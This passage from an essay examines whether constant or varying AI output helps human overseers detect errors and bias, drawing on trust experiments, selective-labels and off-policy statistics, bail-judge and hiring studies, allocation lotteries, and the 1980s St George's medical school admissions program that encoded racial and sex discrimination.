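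One of the questions was a logic puzzle that asks which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Olive has a sister, and Keira and Clarissa have brothers. Keira was born first in her family, and the other two women were born last in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers reproduced in the paper begin by naming Keira, so a reader who relied on agreement among the answers would have chosen the wrong woman.

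In a similar but larger experiment, 252 people each read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower. After statistical adjustment for factors such as the share of correct passages, they also understood the material better, but this benefit was clear only with two passages. People who read three tended to side with the majority, and the extra reading may have tired them.

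The participants had also guessed the answer beforehand, which makes it possible to see who changed their minds:

| What the passages said | People whose first guess differed from the AI's (majority) answer | Number who switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 15 | 14 |
| Two or three passages, all agreeing | 42 | 40 |
| Three passages, split two to one | 54 | 38 |

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI. Among those who initially guessed correctly, 18 of 19 gave up the right answer when every passage was wrong, compared with 11 of 16 when one of the three passages supported it. The numbers are small, and most people still followed the wrong majority.

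The first two rows of the table matter more for deterministic systems. Two or three agreeing passages were no more persuasive than one, because one had already persuaded nearly everyone. Most chatbots show one answer at a time. If a user never asks twice, making that answer constant is unlikely to increase their trust much, because they had little doubt to begin with.

### Losing correct advice

Inconsistency can also make people less willing to accept correct answers. The main experiment by Kim and colleagues could not measure this effect because it included no correct answers that looked inconsistent. In that experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. People agreed with Theta's wrong answers 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted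 itself. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million.

Only three of the 12 wrong explanations, and none of the correct ones, contained contradictions. Something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious, so the benefit is less clear than it looks.

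*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which 604 people did the same kind of task, but with contradictions deliberately written into half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. People agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% of the time when it wasn't. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference. If anything, people agreed more with its wrong answers (80%) than with its right ones (71%), perhaps because the questions were chosen to be outside common knowledge and some of the true answers sounded unlikely.

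These contradictions were within a single answer, so they are only a stand-in for differences between runs. The statistical analysis also assumed that contradictions had the same effect on right and wrong answers. With those caveats, the figures can be used to work out when inconsistency does more harm than good.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If every answer looks consistent, people accept 85% of them. They get 71 questions right, 68 by accepting correct answers and 3 by rejecting wrong ones. Now suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones look inconsistent, and that people accept only 62% of the inconsistent-looking answers. They reject about 2.3 more wrong answers but also about 3.7 more correct ones, so their score drops to just under 70.

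The warning sign in this example is informative, since it appears on half of the wrong answers and only a fifth of the right ones. It still does harm because right answers are four times as common. With these acceptance rates, people gain only if more wrong answers than right ones look inconsistent, which becomes harder to achieve as a model gets more accurate. Similarly, when an event is rare, most alerts from even a decent alarm will be false, and people learn to ignore it or switch it off.

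The calculation assumes that people who distrust an answer pick the other one. A claims manager who can look up the policy loses a few minutes on each false alarm instead of getting the claim wrong, so variation is much more useful to someone who can check the answer.

Another result from the follow-up experiment also favours variation. Before answering, some participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines. They accepted only 57% of the contradictory answers, but 87% of the consistent ones, about the same as the other participants. If this holds more generally, reminding reviewers that they are dealing with a machine makes them more careful only when an answer already looks odd, and they would accept wrong answers with no visible flaw as readily as before.

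### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the extreme case of an assistant that is always wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants trusted it by then.

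An assistant that is always wrong on two-option questions is as useful as one that is always right, because anyone who spots the pattern can choose the other option. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they grew wary of the always-wrong assistant, following it 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the always-right one. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The researchers describe the two assistants as equally persuasive without feedback, and don't interpret the difference as a preference for bad advice.

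Reliance on the assistant started high and fell only when people saw evidence that it was wrong. As in the flight simulator, the error rate stayed constant over a series of different problems. Jones and colleagues didn't have participants ask the assistant the same question repeatedly, and five conversations are far fewer than a claims manager would have in a week. But the participants paid attention to each question and had up to five minutes to discuss it, and they still couldn't tell a perfect adviser from a useless one.

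In the flight simulator, people who had nothing else to do caught the failures very efficiently, so attention was enough. But a person can pay close attention to a wrong answer about physics or an unfamiliar policy clause and still not notice the error. If variation does keep people alert, it will help them catch repeated errors mainly in work where an attentive person can recognise the error on sight.

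In other cases, reviewers need something to compare the answer with. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding source links to an unexplained answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. The contradictions in the follow-up study did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones as well. Links also work just as well when the output never changes, which counts against the premise that nothing practical can replace variation. But links again depend on human effort, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one.

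### Does variance keep people alert?

Reasonably good evidence shows that people trust an AI less when they see it give conflicting answers, and some evidence suggests that they read more carefully. The evidence that this alertness carries over to other answers, including ones the AI gets wrong every time, is much weaker. It depends on the flight-simulator result and on the assumption that changing answers affect people the same way changing failure rates do.

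A direct test would be fairly simple. Two groups of reviewers, all with other work to do, would check the same set of claims, which would include repeated errors. One group could rerun any claim on a model whose answers sometimes change, and the other on a model whose answers never change. If the first group caught more of the repeated errors, variance would be keeping people alert. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown and could be zero.

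Even a large effect would apply only to reviewers who see the variation. If an insurer's staff read one output per claim and never rerun any, making the output constant would do little to reduce their alertness. To keep them alert, the insurer would probably do better to reduce their other tasks during reviews or mix in test cases with known errors.

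## What overseers learn from disagreement between decision-makers

Test cases with known errors work only if somebody knows the right answers, and for many decisions about people, nobody does. If a lender wrongly rejects every self-employed applicant, its repayment records won't show the mistake, because those applicants never got a loan to repay.

Researchers call this missing-outcome problem "selective labels" because the decision selects which outcomes get recorded. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives another example, an employer that sees the job performance of only the people it hires.

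*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the gap also makes a credit-scoring model look more accurate than it is when the lender tests it only on accepted applicants, whom an earlier model rated least risky. The researchers could check this because a real lender had approved some loans at random. Adding rejected applicants to the training data, with guesses about how they would have behaved, improved the models only modestly.

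Disagreement between decision-makers gives overseers some of the outcomes they would otherwise lack. If one loan officer rejects a certain kind of applicant and another approves similar people, the second officer's loans show how the first officer's rejected applicants might have done. The disagreement is a warning sign, and it also gives overseers results to check the rejections against. A single fixed rule prevents this comparison because everyone with the same file gets the same decision.

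### A prejudiced screener and a consistent algorithm

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, worked out when an algorithm trained on a noisy person's decisions can correct that person's discrimination. The model goes like this, with invented names for the two groups:

1. Half of all job applicants are locals and half are newcomers. Newcomers are more likely to pass the job test. Their chance is p₁, and the locals' chance is p₀.
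2. A screener chooses whom to test. The screener earns a reward when a candidate passes, but also gets some satisfaction from choosing a local.
3. The screener's mood varies, perhaps with the weather or a football result, and sometimes this is enough to make the screener choose a newcomer. The probability of that is q, which is at most one half.
4. An engineer receives the records. Each applicant has a 1 for taking the test and passing it, and a 0 otherwise, so an untested applicant looks the same as one who failed.
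5. The engineer trains an algorithm to predict this score for each group. From then on, the algorithm always picks the group with the higher prediction.

The average score is q × p₁ for newcomers and (1 − q) × p₀ for locals. The algorithm therefore picks newcomers only if

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose 60% of newcomers and 40% of locals would pass, so the threshold is 0.4. The table shows the results when the screener makes 1,000 choices, each between one local and one newcomer.

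| | Low noise (q = 0.20) | High noise (q = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers tested | 200 | 450 |
| Newcomers who passed | 120 | 270 |
| Locals tested | 800 | 550 |
| Locals who passed | 320 | 220 |
| Total passes with the screener | 440 | 490 |
| Group the algorithm always picks | Locals | Newcomers |
| Total passes with the algorithm | 400 | 600 |

The algorithm does worse than the prejudiced screener when noise is low, since the screener's moods gave some newcomers a chance, but it does much better when noise is high.

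If the screener's mood never affects decisions, no newcomer ever takes the test. The algorithm then copies the screener exactly, and Cowgill points out that testing it on more of the screener's decisions won't reveal the discrimination, because it fits them perfectly. The fit is much worse when the screener is noisy enough for the algorithm to correct the discrimination. An engineer who prefers projects where the algorithm fits the screener's decisions well will therefore avoid the ones where it could help most.

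Noise has no such benefit if the screener doesn't discriminate. That screener usually picks newcomers, and an algorithm does better by picking them every time.

Even in the high-noise example, the algorithm underrates newcomers. It gives them an average score of 0.27, against 0.22 for locals. That is a ratio of about 1.2, when the true ratio of pass rates is 1.5. The two ratios match only if the screener chooses completely at random. If the people marking the test also discriminate, noise in the screening may not be enough to correct the algorithm's preference for locals. In this example, if they reject more than a third of the newcomers' passes, the algorithm will pick locals no matter how noisy the screener is.

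A bigger difference in quality between newcomers and locals lowers the threshold for q. If 80% of newcomers and 20% of locals would pass, q only has to exceed 0.2. Cowgill also writes that strong discrimination takes less noise to correct than mild discrimination, but in the model it takes more. A stronger preference for locals makes q smaller, so the screener's moods have to vary more for q to reach the same threshold.

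The threshold exists only because the records count untested applicants as failures. In the low-noise column, 60% of the newcomers who took the test passed, compared with 40% of the locals. An overseer who separated "failed" from "never tested" would spot the discrimination from those 200 newcomers, even though the algorithm misses it. So an overseer may need much less noise than the algorithm, but still needs some. The overseer's inference also depends on Cowgill's assumption that the screener's moods are unrelated to an applicant's quality. If the screener tested only newcomers who seemed exceptional in some unrecorded way, their 60% pass rate would be weak evidence about the rest.

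### What 268 judges revealed

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses real disagreement between judges to test an algorithm. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The researchers built an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. It used the current charge and criminal history, but not race, and recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that New York City's judges released.

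They defined discrimination as a gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. To measure it, they had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

This was possible because judges differ in leniency. New York assigns cases almost at random within each court and time period, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose 20% of released defendants misbehave when judges release 60%, and 25% do when judges release 80%. A straight line through these two points reaches 30% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if all defendants were released. Arnold and colleagues describe this as extrapolating to a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone.

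Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would misbehave if released, and that 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants would misbehave and were also recommended for release. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that the algorithm recommended releasing about 65% of the white defendants who would misbehave and 49% of the Black defendants who would. Averaged over all defendants, the gap in release recommendations between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way was 7.9 percentage points, about three quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points.

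An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. An overseer who ignored the missing outcomes would therefore still have found most of the discrimination. But without the judges' disagreement, the overseer couldn't have known that the simple estimate was close. New York also released most defendants, so most outcomes were visible, whereas an employer that rejects 95% of applicants sees far fewer.

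*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the same differences between judges to estimate that discrimination, in this broad sense, accounted for about two thirds of the racial gap in the judges' own release rates. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used these differences to build algorithms that removed the disparity and also predicted misconduct more accurately.

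### If one algorithm decided every case

Each judge gives the researchers one point on a graph of release rates and misconduct. If one algorithm decided every case, there would be only one point, which is too few to fit a line. Researchers could still use the old judges' records, but these would become less relevant as laws and defendants changed.

Some variation might remain. Judges who receive only a recommendation can overrule it, and some will do so more often than others. A city might also change its risk threshold from one year to the next, although the defendants might change too.

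Run-to-run variance in an AI model could also serve as an accidental experiment. If a lender's model approves a certain kind of applicant on 30% of runs, some of them get loans and the lender sees whether they repay. But if it rejects them on every run, the lender doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. This randomness is therefore most informative about applicants for whom the model's decision varies, and least about errors it makes on every run. Even a deterministic model may produce a little of this information if irrelevant differences in wording lead it to approve one applicant and reject another with the same finances.

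Human experts can cause the same difficulty when they agree too consistently. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical corrections for selective labels often fail, even when the records include everything relevant. They suggest using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if the experts are usually right when they agree, but it preserves any bias they share, as a formula fitted to their judgments would.

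### Estimating the value of an untried rule

An overseer who suspects that a rule is wrong will want to know whether another would do better. Trying out the new rule might be expensive or harmful, so statisticians estimate its value from records made under the old one. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting:

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

- V is the estimated value of the new rule per case.
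- n is the number of past cases, and Σ means adding up over all of them.
- xᵢ is the information recorded about case i, such as the applicant's income.
- aᵢ is the action taken in that case, such as "approve".
- rᵢ is the result, such as the lender's profit or loss.
- π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the old rule would choose that action for someone with that information. This is the propensity.
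- π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the same probability under the new rule.

Suppose the old rule gave each of 100 similar applicants a 20% chance of approval, and the new rule would approve them all. Under the old rule, the lender made 20 loans, of which 15 earned $100 each and 5 lost $200 each, for a total profit of $500. Each approved applicant gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, because they represent themselves and four rejected applicants. The rejected applicants get a weight of zero, because the new rule would never reject them. The new rule's estimated profit is 5 × $500 ÷ 100, or $25 per applicant.

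Now suppose the old rule rejected all 100. The weight for an approval would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and there are no approvals to apply it to. If an analyst still runs the calculation on the 100 rejections, every weight is zero and the estimated value is $0, whether the loans would have made or lost money.

To avoid this, the old rule must have had some chance of taking every action that the new rule might take. *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* (2023) calls this condition overlap. Without overlap, collecting more records under the same deterministic rule doesn't help. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) calls the answer in this case "unidentified rather than merely noisy", meaning that even unlimited data would be compatible with different answers.

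Online advertising has this problem on a large scale. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes auctions in which the highest bidder's advertisement always appears, so the records contain no data on how the losing advertisements would have performed in its place.

Very small approval probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If the old rule approved 1% of a group, each approved applicant gets a weight of 100, and a single default can change the estimate substantially. The method also assumes that the old decisions depended only on recorded information and chance. If loan officers approved people who made a good impression in person, those people may be poor stand-ins for the rejected applicants.

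### Either side of a cutoff

A deterministic rule still leaves useful evidence near its cutoff. If a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600, applicants who score 600 are probably much like those who score 599. The repayments of applicants who score 600 therefore suggest what would happen if the lender lowered the cutoff slightly.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea at Mercari, an online marketplace that used a deterministic rule to decide which customers got a coupon. The paper compared customers on either side of the rule's boundary and predicted that offering the coupon to more people would raise revenue by more than it cost. But estimating the value of a completely different rule required assuming that a coupon has the same average effect on all kinds of customers. Without that assumption,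 the comparison is valid only for customers near the boundary.

Lenders have less to compare, because they don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. But the applicants who barely pass can still reveal a bias. Suppose a rule wrongly deducts 150 points from self-employed people. A self-employed applicant who scores 600 would have scored 750 without the deduction, so the self-employed applicants who barely pass should repay more often than the others who barely pass. An overseer could notice this even though the rule never varies. If the rule instead rejects all self-employed applicants, the overseer has no repayments from them to compare.

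### Accidental and deliberate experiments

The obvious objection to keeping human noise for this information is that it treats people unfairly. A defendant may stay in jail because the case went to a strict judge. *Noise* co-author Cass Sunstein summarises a study of bail decisions in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, on the Blog of the APA. The study estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The strictest judges didn't limit their strictness to the riskiest defendants. With better choices, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing fewer than half as many people.

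As Cowgill notes, that study relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, so the judges' disagreements provided some of the evidence for replacing the judges. This doesn't mean courts should preserve the disagreements forever, and Cowgill concedes that experiments arising from noise are "inefficient and poorly targeted". People's moods affect decisions that nobody needs to learn about, and nobody records how likely each decision was.

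A lender can learn more at less cost by limiting a lottery to the applicants it may be misjudging. Suppose a lender rejects 4,000 people a year, 400 of them self-employed. If it approves 2% of the rejected applicants at random, it makes 80 extra loans, but only about 8 go to self-employed people. If it suspects an error in how it treats the self-employed, it can instead approve one in five of those 400 at random, which also makes 80 loans. If 80% of the self-employed applicants would repay, an estimate of their repayment rate will typically be off by about 14 percentage points with 8 loans, and by about 4 or 5 with 80. If the 80 loans lose $500 each on average, the experiment costs $40,000.

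The lender set the probability of approval, so it can calculate inverse-propensity weights without having to estimate that probability. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that giving every action an equal chance can produce very inaccurate estimates in small samples, while better-chosen probabilities reach the same accuracy with fewer cases. But concentrating the loans on suspected errors leaves less money for finding errors that nobody suspects, so it makes sense to spread some of them more widely.

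The model can remain deterministic. A separate program can run the lottery and record the draw after the model has made its decision. Engineers can then still reproduce the model's output exactly.

An algorithm can experiment without making random choices. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested two algorithms for choosing which job applicants a large company should interview. One picked those with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other also gave weight to uncertainty. If two applicants had the same predicted chance, it preferred the one whose prediction was less certain, and then learned from the result. Given the same data, it would always make the same choice.

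| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm using the highest prediction | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm that favoured uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Learning about unfamiliar applicants lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points, but the exploring algorithm still did far better than the recruiters. Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates in the table from past applications, since the company didn't use either algorithm to choose interviewees. They used inverse-propensity weighting, which worked because the recruiters had interviewed enough people similar to those the algorithms selected.

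### Drawing lots over people

A lender needs outcomes only for people it would otherwise reject, so it can run a lottery among them without turning away anyone it would have approved. This removes much of the unfairness, but two applicants in the lottery with identical files may still get different answers, which constant output was supposed to prevent. A borrower who defaults may also be worse off than one who never got the loan. When places are limited, as with job interviews, giving one to a lottery winner also means denying it to someone else.

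*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that lotteries can be fairer than fixed rules even if nobody learns anything from them. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a scarce good even when somebody else has a slightly stronger one. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney. Broome proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

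Their other argument concerns many organisations using the same system. If five employers each reject 75% of applicants using one deterministic model, the same 75% are rejected everywhere. If the employers decided independently, all five would reject only about 24% of applicants. Jain and colleagues found in simulations that, with more than two decision-makers, a lottery that lowered the expected benefit by 2% could reduce the number of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

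The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery would sometimes be grossly unfair, for example if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond by giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss data, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Drawing lots for half of the places reduced the benefit by only 0.8%.

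That compromise makes the lottery fairer but less useful for finding errors. In the Swiss example, anyone who scored below the 62.5th percentile had no chance of a place. If the model confidently underrates a whole group, its members may all score below that cutoff, and overseers would then never see how any of them do with a place. An overseer looking for repeated errors would have to give some of these people a chance too, which is harder to defend to the people who lose a place as a result.

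Jain and colleagues reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because prejudice can concentrate its bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a separate judgment and isn't competing with the others for a scarce good. On that view, a court that handed every bail decision to one algorithm would lose the judges' disagreements and couldn't replace them by releasing people at random. But it could keep assigning some cases to human judges almost at random, as courts do now.

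## When consistency makes a bias easier to prove

A court or an insurer that hands every case to one algorithm loses the disagreements between its decision-makers, but investigators can test the algorithm as often as they like. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that this can make discrimination easier to find in an algorithm than in a person, a case they had made at greater length in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). If they are right, constant output makes at least this kind of error easier for overseers to detect.

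### Changing one fact

A job applicant who suspects discrimination has to show why a manager chose somebody else. The manager may lie, or may not know the real reason. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but kept denying that this had influenced them. The firm's records may not settle the question either. If the firm hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, there are too few cases to tell whether it passed over anyone equally qualified.

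An investigator can run an applicant's file through an algorithm, change one fact, such as the applicant's sex, and run it again. This test wouldn't work on a manager, who would remember the first file and guess the purpose of the second.

The test is a partial exception to the premise that bias can't be measured without reference answers. If sex is irrelevant to the job, both versions of the file should get the same score, whatever the right score is. Subtracting one score from the other therefore leaves only the effect of the changed fact. But errors that the two versions share also cancel, so the test wouldn't detect that a model undervalues every claim by 10%.

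An investigator can test for bias by changing a detail of the input and comparing the scores before and after. If the system always gives the same input the same score, any difference must come from the change. When scores vary between runs, the investigator needs repeated runs to separate the effect of the change from random variation.

One pair of runs may be enough to show whether a simple scoring formula discriminates. A language model is harder to test, because even a deterministic one can change its answer when a file is reworded without changing its meaning. Replacing "Mr" with "Ms" might change one application from acceptance to rejection and another from rejection to acceptance. To show discrimination, the investigator would have to repeat the change on many files and find that the answers usually move in the same direction.

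### The records an investigator needs

Kleinberg and colleagues don't think that algorithms are automatically easy to investigate. They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which builds the screener out of past data, and they want companies to keep enough material to examine both. Their argument requires access to:

1. The screener, in a form that an investigator can run on real and altered files.
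2. The training data, which show whose records the trainer used.
3. The outcome that the trainer had to predict. A police force that trains an algorithm on arrests will hire different officers from one that trains it on rapport with the community.
4. The list of facts about each applicant that the trainer could use.
5. The training procedure, so that somebody else can repeat it.

In systems where people can overrule the algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues add that good records would also show each case in which someone did.

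These records reveal different kinds of misconduct. An employer could deliberately hire its least productive minority applicants for a while, so that the data made the whole group look unproductive. An investigator might find the low scores by running the screener, but would need the data to discover their cause. If a programmer had instead hidden a deduction from women's scores in the code, an outsider could detect it by training a new screener from the same materials, because the new one should predict noticeably better.

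The screener, the trainer and the data must all be "fixed, stored objects". Some systems, such as those that place online ads, retrain so often that their owners may not keep a copy of the version that made a particular decision. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules on access and storage, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect.

Investigators need a model to be stored, whether or not it is deterministic. They can learn a lot by running a stored model many times, even if its answers vary, but they can learn nothing from a deterministic model that its owner has deleted. An insurer that rents a language model from another company can usually run it but rarely has the training data, and almost no one could afford to retrain a leading model as a check. The argument therefore applies much better to a bank's credit formula than to a chatbot.

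Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, applies similar reasoning to public agencies. He argues that algorithms prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors by eliminating noise. He accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination if their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, result from discrimination. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he recommends weighing costs against benefits to decide where governments should use algorithms.

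The claim about errors depends on how the agency removes the noise, since fixing a random seed makes a system consistent without making it more accurate on average. The claim about unequal treatment is true of two people with identical files, but it doesn't cover people whose files differ only in a fact that shouldn't affect the decision.

### How many cases it takes to detect a bias

The statistical argument for consistency is separate from the legal one. Suppose an overseer has reference answers for a sample of cases and wants to know whether a system's average error differs from zero. The number of cases needed is roughly

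n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ b² = 7.84 × σ² ÷ b²

- b is the size of the bias that the overseer wants to be able to detect.
- σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the checked cases.
- 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate. An unbiased system would fail the test 5% of the time.
- 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a bias of size b if it exists. Here it is 80%.

If an insurer's payouts are $2 too high on average and the errors have a standard deviation of $10, the overseer needs to check 7.84 × 100 ÷ 4 = 196 claims. With a standard deviation of $2, the formula gives 8, though an exact calculation for such a small sample gives 10. This example illustrates Kahneman's remark that an algorithm has no noise to hide its bias.

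The calculation requires knowing the right payout for every claim in the sample. If an expert has to work out each one, using 196 claims instead of 8 could add several weeks of work. Without these reference answers, the overseer can't calculate the errors that go into the formula, so a smaller σ doesn't help.

Making output constant also removes less of σ than the example suggests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a model's scores into prediction variance (from differences between runs) and data variance (from differences between questions). The same division applies to errors. A model may overpay for carpets and underpay for roofs on every run, and those differences remain when the runs stop varying.

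Say the insurer's variance of 100 consists of 64 from differences between runs and 36 from differences between claims. The number of reference answers needed to detect a $2 bias then depends on how the insurer produces each payout:

| How the insurer produces each payout | Variance of the errors across claims | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| One run, output varies | 100 | 196 |
| One run, fixed seed | 100 | 196 |
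| Mean of 4 runs | 52 | 102 |
| Mean of very many runs | 36 | 71 |

Fixing the seed doesn't reduce the work if the random draws affect different claims in unrelated ways. Each claim keeps whatever deviation it got, so the scatter that used to appear between runs now appears between claims. Averaging does reduce the work, but it can't bring the number needed below 71. That number could fall to 8 only if the errors were almost the same on every claim.

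*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a similar limit for questions marked right or wrong, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. At that limit, the 196 cases would fall to about 66. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), repeating the same design doesn't average out the effects of the model, the temperature or the scoring method.

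Differences between runs may matter very little. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 physics answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The average fractional error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197. Temperature had far less effect than giving the model a solution to mark against, which lowered the error to about 0.11 when the solution was correct and raised it to about 0.36 when it was false. This was one model on one set of questions, but for that task, setting the temperature to zero would have done almost nothing to make a bias easier to measure.

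An overseer can also get the benefit of averaging by taking the mean of many runs on each test claim, while customers still receive single answers that vary from run to run.

The formula also works for the change-one-fact test, with pairs of runs in place of checked cases. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two runs has a variance of 200, and detecting an effect of 2 points on one file takes about 392 pairs. Constant output reduces that to one pair, but a program that scores a file in a second could finish all 392 in about a quarter of an hour. Most of the advantage of testing a program instead of a human decision-maker therefore comes from being able to rerun it, even if its output varies.

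### The admissions program at St George's

The best-known test of this kind took place in London in 1986 and used a single pair of runs. St George's Hospital Medical School had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the school interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those interviewed. Most rejections therefore happened before anyone had met the applicant.

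Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the people who read the forms, and in the 1970s he began writing a program to do it for them. He wanted to save time. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors, so that every applicant would get the same evaluation. He studied how he and his colleagues chose and adjusted the program until it made similar choices, so it was in effect a model of the selection panel's judgment.

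By 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, then used race and sex in the score. IEEE Spectrum, citing the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that later investigated, gives the weights as 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman. The editorial reports that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That would be up to 240 people over the four years the program did the selecting.

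Franglen's comparison with the panel could not have exposed this, because the program was copying the panel's own bias, as the editorial points out.

### How somebody found out

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, writes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and "saw nothing wrong". IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review after some staff grew concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. The reviewers noticed that name and place of birth affected the score, but Franglen assured them the effect was marginal.

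In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, complained that the program discriminated. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential so that Collier, who had worked on discrimination for years, would not hear of it.

Collier knew nothing of this but had suspicions. When he interviewed applicants, he saw a handwritten number on each form and guessed that it had decided who got an interview. He wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school selected students. The one reply he received didn't address his concerns, and the dean told him in a corridor that he wouldn't understand the program.

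In November 1986 he happened to walk past an open door while Evans was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to make the current applicant a white man, and the score was 19, which meant an interview. When he asked Evans to change the same applicant to a non-white woman, the score became 37, which meant rejection.

Collier was writing 34 years later, but the 18-point gap in his figures equals the sum of the Commission's weights, 15 and 3. His figures also suggest that points were added, not taken off as IEEE Spectrum describes, because on his account a higher score was worse.

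Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission in December 1986, according to the editorial. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but chose not to serve the formal notice that the law allowed. The school offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

Constant output made Collier's test more convincing. If the scores had varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10, two runs of an unchanged file would have differed by 18 points or more about one time in five, and Franglen could have blamed chance. But Collier could have answered him with only about five pairs of runs. Evans's decision to let Collier into the room mattered much more than the constant output.

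### The schools without a program

The case is very strong evidence for Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. Two runs of a program produced the proof that years of prejudiced human selection had not. The discrimination was also written down as a rule, so the Commission didn't have to infer anyone's motives. IEEE Spectrum concludes that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had put its discrimination into a computer program.

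The figures for other schools support this. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. An overseer who looked only at the students would have investigated Westminster first. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* uses St George's to show that a high share of minority students doesn't prove that admissions are fair.

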